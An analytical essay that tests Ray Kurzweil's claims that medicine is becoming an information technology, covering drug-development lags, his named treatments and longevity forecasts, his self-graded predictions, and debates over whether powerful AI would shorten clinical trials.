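Chinese scientists shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus around January 11, 2020. According to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the sequence for their RNA vaccine on January 13, and the first volunteer received a dose 63 days later. In June, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020) asked in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* whether a vaccine might take 17 months instead of the 17 years people often quote for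 medical research. A vaccine took less than a year. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* reports that regulators had authorised at least ten vaccines in some form by the end of 2020.

Much of the work behind the COVID-19 vaccines was done before the pandemic. Scientists had proposed RNA vaccines in 1988, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to modify RNA so that the immune system would not react against it. The lag from those dates was 32 or 15 years, which is ordinary. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* reports that others had spent decades developing the fatty particles that carry the RNA into cells. Research on two related viruses, SARS and MERS, had also shown which viral protein a vaccine should imitate. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* compares companies that produced RNA vaccines quickly with others that did not, and finds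 an overwhelming difference in how ready their technology was. Some companies succeeded and others failed under the same national regulations, so cooperative regulators can't fully explain the speed.

Money removed much of the remaining delay. Companies normally wait for good results from one step before they pay for the next. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* describes how governments took on enough of the risk in 2020 that companies could start large trials and build factories before knowing whether the vaccines worked. The pandemic itself also sped up the trials, because infections accumulated quickly. Pfizer began its main trial, with tens of thousands of volunteers, in late July. By mid-November it had 170 cases, more than the 164 it needed for the final analysis. A company testing an Alzheimer's drug can't get an answer in four months, however much it spends.

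The biology also favoured a COVID-19 vaccine. Most people who catch COVID-19 recover, so their immune systems can control the virus, whereas people almost never clear HIV on their own. *Pandemics and the English Language* points out that equally skilled scientists had worked on an HIV vaccine for almost 40 years without clear success.

*Comparing research and development, launch, and scale up timelines of 18 vaccines* gives part of the credit to rapid sequencing, which let designers start within days. But scientists also sequenced the SARS virus within weeks in the spring of 2003, and no vaccine followed. They had no proven RNA method then, and the outbreak ended that summer, before anyone could run a large trial.

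IFP, an American think tank, argues that RNA vaccines were held back mainly by a lack of resources, since developers solved the remaining problems within months once governments paid them to. That is plausible for 2005 to 2020, and it means the lag between a discovery and its medical use can shrink a great deal. But the same explanation doesn't fit HIV vaccines, so we can't assume it applies everywhere.

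### What would prove the reply wrong?

One would expect few new treatments by 2010 whether or not genomics was going to transform medicine. The critics could fairly say that Clinton had promised too much and that cheap sequencing had not yet shortened the usual lag. But they had no good grounds for saying that the treatments would never come, nor did Saenz have any for saying that treatments were on an exponential curve.

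The draft genome is now 26 years old. That is slightly longer than the typical lag from a key discovery to a drug, but ten years short of the median McNamee's team found. Treatments have arrived at about the pace one would expect from an ordinary lag. Most of the 37 gene and RNA treatments rely on genes that researchers had linked to disease before 2000, including those for haemophilia, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and spinal muscular atrophy. It is still early to judge what cheap sequencing itself has contributed.

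Large genetic surveys of common diseases became routine between about 2005 and 2015. With a lag of 22 to 25 years, many of the drugs they inspired should arrive between 2027 and 2040. If few have arrived by 2040, the advocates can no longer argue that it is too early to judge. Signs should appear well before then, because a promising treatment that has had no human study within about 12 years will probably never get one.

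Saenz's exponential version is easier to refute if its defenders name a doubling time. If approvals of gene and RNA treatments double every five years, regulators should approve about 38 between 2026 and 2030 and about 76 in the next five years. If they approve about 20 in each period, progress is linear.

Testing whether the lag itself is shrinking takes more care, because any drug based on a gene discovered in 2010 has had at most 16 years to win approval. The successes to date would therefore look fast even if nothing had changed. A fairer test is to measure what share of all disease genes found in a given period led to an approved drug within 15 years of discovery. If medicine has become an information technology, that share should be clearly higher for genes found between 2005 and 2010 than for those found between 1985 and 1990.

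The defence also makes Kurzweil's later dates harder to support. If the median lag stays at 36 years, half of the drugs approved in 2045 will act on targets whose research had taken off by 2009. Kurzweil expects robots in the brain's capillaries in the 2030s. Anyone who accepts that forecast, and also excuses the first decade of genomics because lags are long, needs a reason to expect much shorter lags within the next few years.

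## Did the critics choose the wrong test, and how did the advocates' own medical forecasts turn out?

Kurzweil also answered that the critics had defined genomics too narrowly and missed how much else was changing in medicine. This answer did not depend on waiting longer. He also published forecasts about specific treatments and life expectancy, and the dates for several have passed. He was right about the price of sequencing and about one important cancer drug, but far too optimistic about how quickly people's lives would lengthen.

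### Too narrow a test?

Kurzweil (2010), in *The new era of health + medicine as info-tech*, compared the disappointment with genomics to an old argument about AI. Many people once used "AI" to mean expert systems, programs that follow rules supplied by human specialists, and critics listed everything such programs would never do. Kurzweil agreed with the critics about expert systems, but he thought AI was a much broader field. It went on to succeed with other methods, especially pattern recognition.

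Kurzweil thought the word "genomics" misled people in the same way. It seems to cover everything to do with genes, but geneticists mostly studied one gene at a time, or one DNA letter that varies between people, and asked whether it predicted a disease. He compared a gene to a line of code. The lines of a program work together, so a programmer usually can't say which line produces which feature. Correcting one faulty line sometimes fixes the program, but nobody would try to understand software that way. He wrote that single-letter variants had never impressed him much and that he saw them as a first step.

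On this view, the Human Genome Project gave biologists the genome's sequence, but they still had to learn the shapes of proteins, how proteins act on one another, and how the 97 percent of the genome that does not code for proteins helps to control the rest. Kurzweil called this work "even more daunting" than sequencing. He also passed on Craig Venter's point that many of the faults behind single-gene diseases do their damage while the body is developing, so a drug that corrects the fault years later leaves the damage in place.

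Most of this biology has held up. But the Discover blogger and Collins asked about treatments and health care in general, not predictions from single genes. A wider definition of genomics answers them only if the wider field had already produced many treatments.

Kurzweil's examples also fit his argument badly. The melanoma drug he praised attacks the product of one mutated gene. RNA interference, as he described it, turns off one gene. The lung treatment he was helping to develop adds one, and his favourite mouse experiment removed one. In his analogy, each of these corrects a single line of code. Genomics has also done best with single genes since then, as each of the 37 new gene and RNA treatments works on a particular gene.

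Kurzweil's reply also concedes part of the critics' case. If understanding the genome is a separate and harder job than sequencing it, we can't use the falling price of sequencing to predict when we will understand the genome. Kurzweil avoids the critics' stronger conclusion by adding that understanding is growing exponentially too, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### How would anyone measure understanding?

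In his October 2010 report, Kurzweil limited the law of accelerating returns to information technologies, among which he counted "the understanding of the genome and the brain." He explained that these technologies keep improving because computing, storing or sending a bit of information takes almost no resources. That is a good reason to expect cheaper computers, but biologists usually learn what a gene does from experiments on cells, animals and patients, which take time and materials however little computing costs.

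An exponential law also needs a measurable quantity. For computing, Kurzweil uses calculations per second per dollar. He gives no unit for understanding, so anyone testing the claim has to choose one.

One candidate is how well geneticists can predict a trait from DNA. Height is a convenient trait because it is easy to measure in huge numbers of people. In 2010, with data from about 184,000 people, geneticists could account for roughly 10 percent of the variation in height. In 2022, with data from 5.4 million, they could account for about 40 percent among people of European descent, and much less in other groups. Predictive power had doubled twice in twelve years, while the amount of data had grown about 30-fold. Genes explain about 80 percent of the variation in height, so this measure can double only once more.

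Kurzweil has a better case with protein shapes, since he had named them in 2010 as part of the language biologists needed to learn. In an interview with Science Friday about his 2024 book, he said that people had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins before AlphaFold 2, an AI program from Google DeepMind, did 200 million. That is more than ten doublings. He overstated the program's accuracy when he said it got the shapes exactly right. By its own confidence scores, about 35 percent of its predictions are highly accurate and another 45 percent are good enough for many uses. The advance was still enormous, but one program made it in a single jump. Researchers also can't tell from a protein's shape alone what a drug that binds to it will do to a patient.

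The most useful measure for patients would be the share of drug candidates that succeed in human trials, because people who understood biology better should choose better candidates. That share is still around 10 percent, so it shows no exponential growth to extend. The critics' original complaint was that data can accumulate without anyone understanding them. That complaint would also apply if an advocate preferred a measure with no ceiling, such as the amount of biological data in storage.

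The law is also hard to test because Kurzweil says it applies to a technology once it becomes an information technology. If medicine fails to speed up, he can reply that it has not become one yet. His dates for the change have also moved. His 2006 Scientific American article, *Reprogramming Biology*, placed biology in the early stages of the transition. In October 2010 he wrote that medicine and human biology had "just undergone a grand transformation", but in the 2024 book he wrote that "we are in the process of turning medicine into an information technology". The change can't have been complete in 2010 and still under way in 2024, unless he meant something different by it each time.

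The law is testable if its defender says beforehand what will double and by when. Kurzweil did this for sequencing and, in effect, for life expectancy. He also named treatments he expected to work.

### What became of the treatments he named

In the 2006 article, Kurzweil gave torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, as his example of the new ability to switch enzymes on and off. The drug raises levels of HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of it. Kurzweil wrote that phase 2 trials had shown the drug was effective in halting atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, and that Pfizer was spending a record $1 billion on phase 3.

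Pfizer stopped developing torcetrapib on December 2, 2006 (Honey (2007), *Drug designed to raise HDL levels falls down*). The company and industry analysts had once considered it the most promising drug in Pfizer's pipeline. Scientists monitoring the main trial had found that 82 people taking torcetrapib with a statin had died, compared with 51 taking the statin alone (Mail & Guardian, *Pfizer withdraws heart drug* (2006)). The trial was meant to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but ended after a median follow-up of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician.

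Torcetrapib changed cholesterol levels as intended. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* reports that, after a year, HDL had risen by 72 percent and LDL, the harmful kind, had fallen by 25 percent. But the drug also raised blood pressure and disturbed the balance of salts in the blood. Patients taking it had 25 percent more heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events, and their death rate was 58 percent higher. Imaging trials published in 2007 also found that it did not slow plaque build-up in the coronary arteries.

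Pfizer's chemists could control HDL, but nobody had shown that raising it would protect patients. HDL was a poor predictor of what the drug would do, which is the problem of predictive validity again. In 2012, researchers helped explain the failure when they reported that people who inherit a variant that raises HDL alone have no fewer heart attacks than anyone else. If that result had come ten years earlier, Pfizer might have stopped the drug and saved most of the money, but a count of new treatments would miss that benefit.

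Kurzweil's best choice was PLX4032, which he described in the 2010 essay. The drug attacks melanomas with a particular mutation in the BRAF gene, and he reported that tumours had shrunk in 81 percent of patients with the mutation, a figure from a group of only 32. In the phase 3 trial, tumours shrank in 48 percent of patients given the drug and 5 percent of those given chemotherapy. American regulators approved the drug, now called vemurafenib, in August 2011. The tumours usually start growing again within months, but patients given the drug in the trial lived about four months longer than those given chemotherapy, and doctors have since improved on this by adding a second drug.

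Vemurafenib also depended more on the genome project than most targeted cancer drugs do. Scientists at the Sanger Institute found the BRAF mutation in 2002 by searching tumour DNA systematically, using the draft genome as a guide. Regulators approved the drug nine years later, which is very fast. It was already in its final trial when the critics wrote in 2010.

RNA interference took longer. In 2006 Kurzweil hoped that using it to silence genes would help against viruses, cancer and many other illnesses, and by 2010 he counted hundreds of RNA interference drugs and related projects in development. That November, the drug company Roche gave up on the field, partly because it was hard to get the RNA into the right cells. The first approval came in 2018, for patisiran, which treats nerve damage caused by a faulty transthyretin gene. Regulators had approved at least eight such drugs by the end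 of 2025. Kurzweil was right that the method would work, but all eight drugs act on genes in the liver, which takes up the RNA most easily, and none treats cancer or a virus.

Kurzweil's example of gene therapy came from United Therapeutics, a company he advised and whose board he had joined by 2010. Its researchers took cells from a patient, added a gene, multiplied the cells and injected them back so that they lodged in the lungs. In animals, the treatment had cured pulmonary hypertension, a fatal disease of the lung's blood vessels. Kurzweil wrote in 2006 that it was entering human trials, and in 2010 that it was undergoing them. Only seven patients received the cells in the first trial, published in 2015. They could walk further for some months, but the trial had no comparison group, and one severely ill patient died soon after treatment. A larger trial began in 2017, and regulators have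 not approved the treatment.

Patients with pulmonary hypertension did get a new kind of drug in 2024, when American regulators approved sotatercept, an injected protein that acts on a signalling pathway. Researchers had learned how much that pathway mattered from a gene they found in affected families in 2000. Sotatercept fits Kurzweil's broad account of medicine, in which genes point researchers to pathways and pathways to drugs, better than the example he chose.

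Kurzweil's last example was what he called the fat insulin receptor gene, which lets fat cells respond to insulin and store fat. Researchers at the Joslin Diabetes Center in Boston bred mice whose fat cells lacked it. The mice ate heartily, stayed slim and lived 18 percent longer. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that the researchers were working on the same thing for people and were optimistic. This work has not produced a drug. In 2017, the same laboratory reported removing the receptor from the fat of adult mice, which is closer to what a drug would do. The mice rapidly lost their fat and developed insulin resistance and fatty livers, and they recovered only when new fat cells grew.

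| Example | Main test in people | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | Phase 3, 15,067 patients | Death rate 58% higher | Abandoned in 2006 |
| PLX4032 (vemurafenib) | Phase 3, 675 patients | Median survival 13.6 months, against 9.7 on chemotherapy | Approved in 2011 |
| RNA interference (patisiran, the first such drug) | Phase 3, 225 patients | Nerve function improved in 56%, against 4% on placebo | Approved in 2018 |
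| Gene therapy for pulmonary hypertension | Phase 1, 7 patients | Too small to show a benefit | Not approved |
| Fat insulin receptor gene | None | None | No drug |

Two of the five led to approved drugs, a better record than the 10 percent of candidates that succeed after entering trials, though RNA interference is a whole class of drugs and had many chances to produce one. Kurzweil was fairly good at picking promising research. But his argument depended on his claim that medicine was no longer hit or miss, and the outcomes in the table look much like those of ordinary drug research.

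Drugs that keep many people slim did arrive, but by a different route. Semaglutide and similar drugs imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that researchers discovered in the early 1980s while reading the gene for another hormone. If drugs that draw on any knowledge of genes count, these do, and they help far more people than all gene therapies combined. But the discovery came nearly twenty years before the draft genome, when reading DNA was slow and expensive.

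### Adding a year every year

The 2006 article also contains two numerical forecasts. In one, Kurzweil expected biological information technologies to become 1,000 times more capable in less than a decade. This was too cautious for sequencing, where the cost of a genome fell more than 9,000-fold between 2006 and late 2015.

He did less well when he repeated the exercise in October 2010. He wrote that the new methods of medicine would be a million times more powerful for the same cost in 20 years, which means doubling every year until 2030. At that rate, they would be about 65,000 times more powerful by now, after sixteen doublings. Even the price of sequencing, the most favourable case, has fallen only about 170-fold, from $10,000 to $60.

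The 2006 article's other forecast was that within 15 years people would add more than a year to their remaining life expectancy every year. Someone who gained that much would never get closer to their expected date of death. Kurzweil now calls this point longevity escape velocity, and he has given several dates for it. Luu, a programmer who checked the track records of well-known futurists, traced the forecasts from 2001 and 2016. The latest two come from MIT News and Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever* (2026).

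| Year of forecast | Date for gaining a year per year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | by 2011 | 10 |
| 2006 | by 2021 | 15 |
| 2016 | by 2029 | 13 |
| 2025 | around 2032 | 7 |
| 2026 | by 2032 | 6 |

Luu complains that Kurzweil pushes the date back by more than a year per year. That was true between 2001 and 2016, when the date moved back 18 years in 15 years. Since then it has moved back only three years in ten, so if Kurzweil keeps to 2032, there will soon be a clear test.

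By 2021, the date Kurzweil gave in 2006, American life expectancy had fallen from 77.8 years to 76.4, mainly because of COVID-19 and drug overdoses. It would be unfair to blame him for not foreseeing COVID-19, but his forecast had failed before the pandemic, since life expectancy had risen by only one year between 2006 and 2019, to 78.8. By 2024 it had recovered to 79.0.

These figures are for newborns, but Kurzweil's forecast is about how many years living people have left. On average, an American aged 65 can expect to live about 19.5 more years, and one aged 66 about 18.8. The difference is less than a year because the 66-year-old has already survived a year in which some 65-year-olds die. To reach escape velocity at that age, medicine would have to add 0.7 years to remaining life expectancy every year. Between 2006 and 2024, life expectancy at 65 rose by about one year in total, less than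 a tenth of the rate needed.

The same condition can be put in terms of death rates. In adults, the risk of dying rises by about 9 percent with each year of age, so it doubles roughly every eight years. Suppose medicine also lowers the death rate at every age by a fraction r each year. A person's own risk then changes at a rate of about

9 percent − r

per year. It stops rising only when r reaches 9 percent. In rich countries, death rates among older people have typically fallen by 1 or 2 percent a year in recent decades. Escape velocity would therefore take progress at least four times as fast as medicine usually achieves, and it would have to continue year after year.

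The United States has an unusually poor record for a rich country, so the longest-lived populations make a fairer test. S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois Chicago and colleagues studied eight of them, along with the United States and Hong Kong, from 1990 to 2019. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains slowed in almost all of these populations, with South Korea and Hong Kong the exceptions. Ynetnews' *Increase in human life expectancy slowing significantly, study finds* puts the average gain over the three decades at 6.5 years, or about 0.2 years per year.

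Other studies found the same slowdown. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Europe Life Expectancy Collaborators, 2025) dates it in Europe to around 2011, well before the pandemic, and describes the reasons as still disputed. Kurzweil had expected life expectancy gains of more than one year every year to begin by 2011.

HealthDay's *Pace of improvement in life expectancy has declined* describes a 2025 study that followed people by year of birth. For those born in the early twentieth century, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. The researchers estimate that the pace fell by 37 to 52 percent for later generations. They forecast that no generation they studied will live to 100 on average. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that expected life span would be over 100 by 2019.

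The 0.46 is close to Kurzweil's 2001 claim that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, which he treated as one point on a rising curve. But much of the earlier gain came from saving children, and more than half of the slowdown in the 2025 study comes from deaths before age five. Saving a newborn adds about 80 years to a life, while saving an 80-year-old adds perhaps nine. In rich countries fewer than one child in 100 now dies before age five, so that source of growth is nearly used up.

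Luu also found that the 2001 figure was too high for its time. Life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, where gains in poorer countries that were catching up raised the rate. If Kurzweil had plotted life expectancy since 1950, as he plotted data for computers, he would have seen a roughly straight line starting to flatten.

Curing individual diseases would not be enough to change this. Most people whom doctors save from cancer are old and would die of something else fairly soon, so eliminating cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy. Raising life expectancy by a year every year would take the equivalent of curing cancer every three years, which almost certainly requires slowing ageing itself. Olshansky and his colleagues call radical life extension implausible in this century unless someone can markedly slow biological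 ageing. There is little sign of such slowing so far. William Mair, a biologist who studies ageing, notes in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that average life expectancy has risen while the maximum human lifespan has not.

Life expectancy also depends on smoking, drug overdoses and wars, and a cure for a rare disease hardly changes it. ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* explains that the usual figure is calculated as if death rates will stay as they are, so it doesn't account for future cures. These are good reasons not to judge all of genomics by life expectancy. But Kurzweil chose the measure himself, and he predicted that the biological revolution would show up in it by dates that have passed.

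### How he graded his own medical predictions

In the October 2010 report, Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent. Earlier that year he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and scored himself at 94 percent, so his totals depended on how he divided the text.

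Eleven of Kurzweil's 147 predictions concern health and medicine. He marked nine correct and two partially correct. Most of the eleven are about computers in medicine: remote consultations, software that interprets scans, digital records and worries about their privacy, and virtual reality for training surgeons. Kurzweil knows computing well and foresaw much of this. Only two of the eleven are about understanding or treating disease, so a high score on the list is weak evidence of whether he can forecast treatments.

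The most relevant prediction was that bioengineered treatments would have reduced the toll of cancer, heart disease and other illnesses. As evidence, he cited a fall in American cancer deaths from 200.7 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178.2 in 2007, and in heart disease deaths from 259.9 in 1999 to 211.0 in 2006. These are large declines, but they do not show that bioengineered treatments caused them. By his own figures, deaths from cardiovascular disease had been falling since 1950. He gave much of the credit to better imaging and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, but called only some of these early examples of bioengineering. He did not mention the decline in smoking. He also said that the effect of the new gene-based cancer drugs would appear only in statistics from after 2007. The fairest grade for the prediction would be "partially correct" at best.

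He also predicted that people would be making significant progress in understanding the "information processing basis" of disease. That was true, but it would have been true of almost any recent decade. He mentioned more than a thousand in-development drugs and other treatments that change the information processes of biology, which shows the amount of research but not how much of it would help patients.

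Kurzweil also graded the computing predictions generously. One was that databases would hold patients' lifetime records. A 2008 survey had found that only 38 percent of American doctors used even a partial electronic system, but he marked the prediction correct because its wording did not require the practice to be common. Another was that telemedicine would be widely used and doctors would examine patients by touch from a distance. He showed that doctors held many video consultations, but he cited no routine examinations by touch.

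John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, objected to this kind of grading in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). He wrote that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable", and that the clearest successes often lack originality. His medical example is angiogenesis inhibitors, drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply. In the main text of the 1999 book, Kurzweil wrote only that they would help to reduce cancer. But the book also includes a dialogue in which an imaginary woman from the future tells Kurzweil that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he replies that he was not willing to predict that.

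The cautious version was right. Bevacizumab, the first of these drugs, won approval in the United States in 2004 and lengthened the median survival of patients with advanced bowel cancer by about five months. In 2011, American regulators withdrew its approval for breast cancer because it did not help those patients enough to justify its risks. The version in the dialogue was completely wrong, but he had disowned it in advance, so it did not affect his score.

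Outside graders have been much harsher. Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and put his accuracy at 7 percent. Nine volunteers who assessed 172 statements about 2009 from the 1999 book judged 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A later group graded what the same book said about 2019 and called 24 percent true or weakly true and 67 percent false or weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

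These scores differ partly because the graders used different lists and different standards. A sympathetic grader will pass a vague prediction that a strict one would fail, and nobody has a good way to decide how many of the predictions were obvious. The scores also cover every subject, and many of the worst misses for 2019 concern virtual reality, so they don't measure how accurate his medical forecasts were. Still, none of the outside graders came close to 86 percent. His score was also lower for 2019 than for 2009, the opposite of what one would expect if he were right about the direction of change and only a little early.

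### The dates in the 2024 book

Kurzweil's latest medical forecasts describe four "bridges" to radical life extension. The first is a healthy lifestyle, which can only delay the diseases of old age. The second, which he says we are entering in the 2020s, combines AI with biotechnology to defeat those diseases. He expects the present "trickle" of medical uses of AI to become a flood by the end of the decade, when simulations will also begin to replace human trials. The third, in the 2030s, is tiny AI-controlled robots that will repair individual cells and definitively defeat ageing. The fourth, in the 2040s, is the ability to make digital backups of people's minds.

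In the same chapter, Kurzweil describes the past very differently from how he did in 2001. He now says that gains in life expectancy in developed countries have slowed since about the middle of the twentieth century, because medicine had already dealt with most infectious diseases and the diseases that remain come from within the body. He puts life expectancy in the United States at 74 in 1980 and 76 in 2000. That is a gain of a tenth of a year per year, whereas in 2001 he said the gain was almost half a year per year.

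The new account is more accurate, but it removes the original basis for the forecast. In 2001, Kurzweil presented longevity as an exponential trend and extended it, as he does with computing. In 2024, he described a trend that had been slowing for decades and expected AI to reverse it. AI may do so, but he can't date the reversal by extending the earlier curve, so his date of 2032 depends on how much AI can speed up medicine.

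Kurzweil's forecast may also be harder to check than it sounds. He told his MIT audience in 2025 that the gains would start with people who are most diligent about their health, so national averages might not show them at first. Researchers could still look for the effect in a group of healthy, well-off people in their seventies who receive the best available care. Their risk of death normally rises by about 9 percent with each year of age. If Kurzweil is right, it should stop rising in about 2032 and then begin to fall.

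## Would stronger AI make medicine advance quickly?

Kurzweil now expects AI to reverse the slowdown in longevity, and the heads of some AI companies make the same forecast in more detail. They expect medicine to speed up once machines outdo human researchers. The slow progress of human researchers can't refute that forecast, but it does show which steps take the most time, and some of those steps would take just as long if the researchers were smarter.

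### Amodei's compressed century

The most detailed argument that stronger AI would make medicine advance quickly is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience before he headed the AI company Anthropic. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and directs laboratory robots or people. Millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI's arrival.

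Amodei doesn't think such a system would solve everything within days, because extra intelligence helps little when something else is scarce, just as extra pilots help little when an air force is short of planes. He lists five possible limits. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing. Some systems are too complex for anyone to predict. Laws and customs restrict what people may do, as with clinical trials. The laws of physics also restrict what is possible. He thinks intelligence can be used to get around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment.

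He bases his figure of 50 to 100 years on the rate of major discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many started as small, neglected projects, and some could have come years earlier. Most don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once. Ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years of progress. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and rarely work the first time.

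One of his main examples is CRISPR. Biologists found it in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Cleverer people might have seen the use sooner, but a genius in 1990 would have lacked the data that revealed what CRISPR does. Biologists didn't work out that it protects bacteria from viruses until around 2005, when they had sequenced enough viruses to recognise pieces of viral DNA inside the bacteria.

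Genome sequencing is also on Amodei's list of major discoveries, and he writes that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from such discoveries. Treatments followed from sequencing, but slowly. CRISPR took 11 years to go from a laboratory method to an approved treatment, and RNA vaccines took 15 years from the key chemical discovery. Even if AI invented ten such tools a year, patients would still have to wait for the steps that took up those years, unless AI shortened them too.

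Some of his medical predictions go beyond what the trends he cites support. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year and suggests that AI could cut them by 95 percent or more. At 2 percent a year, they would fall by 87 percent in a century, and a 95 percent cut would take nearly 150 years. He also calls doubling the human lifespan to 150 "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. That increase came largely from preventing childhood deaths, and it has since slowed, so a second doubling would need a treatment for ageing that nobody has yet found.

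Others think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for 5 to 10 years, without explaining why it would stop there. Amodei says in a footnote that he expects AI to build better AI, but he thinks the extra intelligence will matter less and less as other limits take over. They therefore disagree mostly about how tight those limits are.

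### How much of the century would reach patients?

Amodei thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. His forecast depends heavily on this. Suppose AI makes discoveries ten times as fast from the day it arrives, and each discovery leads to a treatment after a fixed delay of L years. For the first L years, patients receive treatments based on older discoveries, at the ordinary pace. After that, treatments arrive ten times as fast. After T years, if T is longer than the delay, patients have received

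L + 10(T − L)

years' worth of ordinary progress.

| Delay from discovery to treatment | Progress after 5 years | Progress after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41 years' worth | 91 years' worth |
| 3 years | 23 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
| 8.3 years | 5 years' worth | 25 years' worth |

The last row uses the median time that innovative drugs now spend in clinical development, as reported in an April 2026 paper by the AI company OpenAI. With that delay, patients would notice nothing unusual for eight years, and then medicine would change very fast.

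In this simple model, a long delay only postpones the acceleration. But the model assumes that AI can keep making discoveries without seeing how earlier treatments turn out. If each round of research depends on the results of the last round of trials, slow trials also slow discovery.

### The case for slower progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect this kind of dependence in many fields. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI methods can improve suddenly, but useful applications take much longer. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but over more than two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could expand each round of practice only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor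 expect that AI will often need experiments on people, such as drug tests, to learn things that people don't already know. They think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

They also expect people and organisations to adopt AI slowly. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. This kind of delay applies less to new drugs. Amodei points out that doctors generally use a drug once it is approved, and they can do so without redesigning the hospital.

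Jack Scannell, who helped to name Eroom's law, is more worried about the data AI will learn from. In his interview with Lubroth, he argued that AI given data from poor biological models would produce wrong answers faster, and that collecting more of the same data would not help. In 2026 the Timmerman Report, a biotechnology publication, similarly argued that very precise data about a weak stand-in for a disease mostly lets researchers describe the wrong thing more precisely.

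It is also hard to tell whether AI has solved this problem. Scannell, Bosley and Hickman (2022), in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, note that raising the correlation between a test's results and patients' outcomes from 0.5 to 0.6 would be very valuable, but that researchers can rarely measure such a small change. A company could therefore have a much better method for choosing drugs and not know it until many of its drugs had been through trials.

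In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo argues that AI developers confuse a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but the company still has to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. She also distinguishes large late trials, which mainly confirm that a drug works, from small early ones, which show researchers how it behaves in the body. AI needs data from the early trials to design better drugs, so people will have to run many more trials before AI can make them a formality.

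Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in older women. Rats without ovaries give researchers an unusually good animal model of it. About 84 percent of phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58 percent across all diseases. Yet only two drugs for it remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so a phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap existing drugs probably discourage investors too. Still, good predictions alone were clearly not enough to produce many new drugs.

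Slow trials also affect which diseases companies study. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared research on blood cancers and solid tumours. The FDA based about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers on an early measurement that stands in for survival, but only about half of those for solid tumours. Private investment was 112 percent higher in blood cancers than in solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 percent.

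Teslo was responding to a February 2026 interview in which, she says, Amodei predicted that trials will take one year. In the transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, proposes that figure, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". But in his 2024 essay, Amodei estimates about a year for the whole process when a drug works very well, so her criticism does apply to him.

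### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A typical new cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a large trial to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug with a large effect needs a much smaller trial.

Drugs with larger effects can be tested with fewer patients or in less time, which supports his argument. Suppose 5 percent of untreated patients break a bone within three years. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect of a drug that prevents 30 percent of these fractures, researchers need about 7,600 patients. If the drug prevents 80 percent, they need only about 750. With 7,600 patients, they could finish testing the stronger drug in about four months, provided it works from the first day. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial was quick partly because the vaccine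 prevented most cases and infections were common.

Many drugs for slow diseases can't meet that condition. If a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease by stopping damage that builds up over ten years, a four-month trial won't show much benefit, even if the eventual benefit is large. A short trial also can't reveal side effects that appear in the third year. And if an existing drug already prevents half of all fractures, fewer are left for a new drug to prevent, so it is harder to show that the new one is better.

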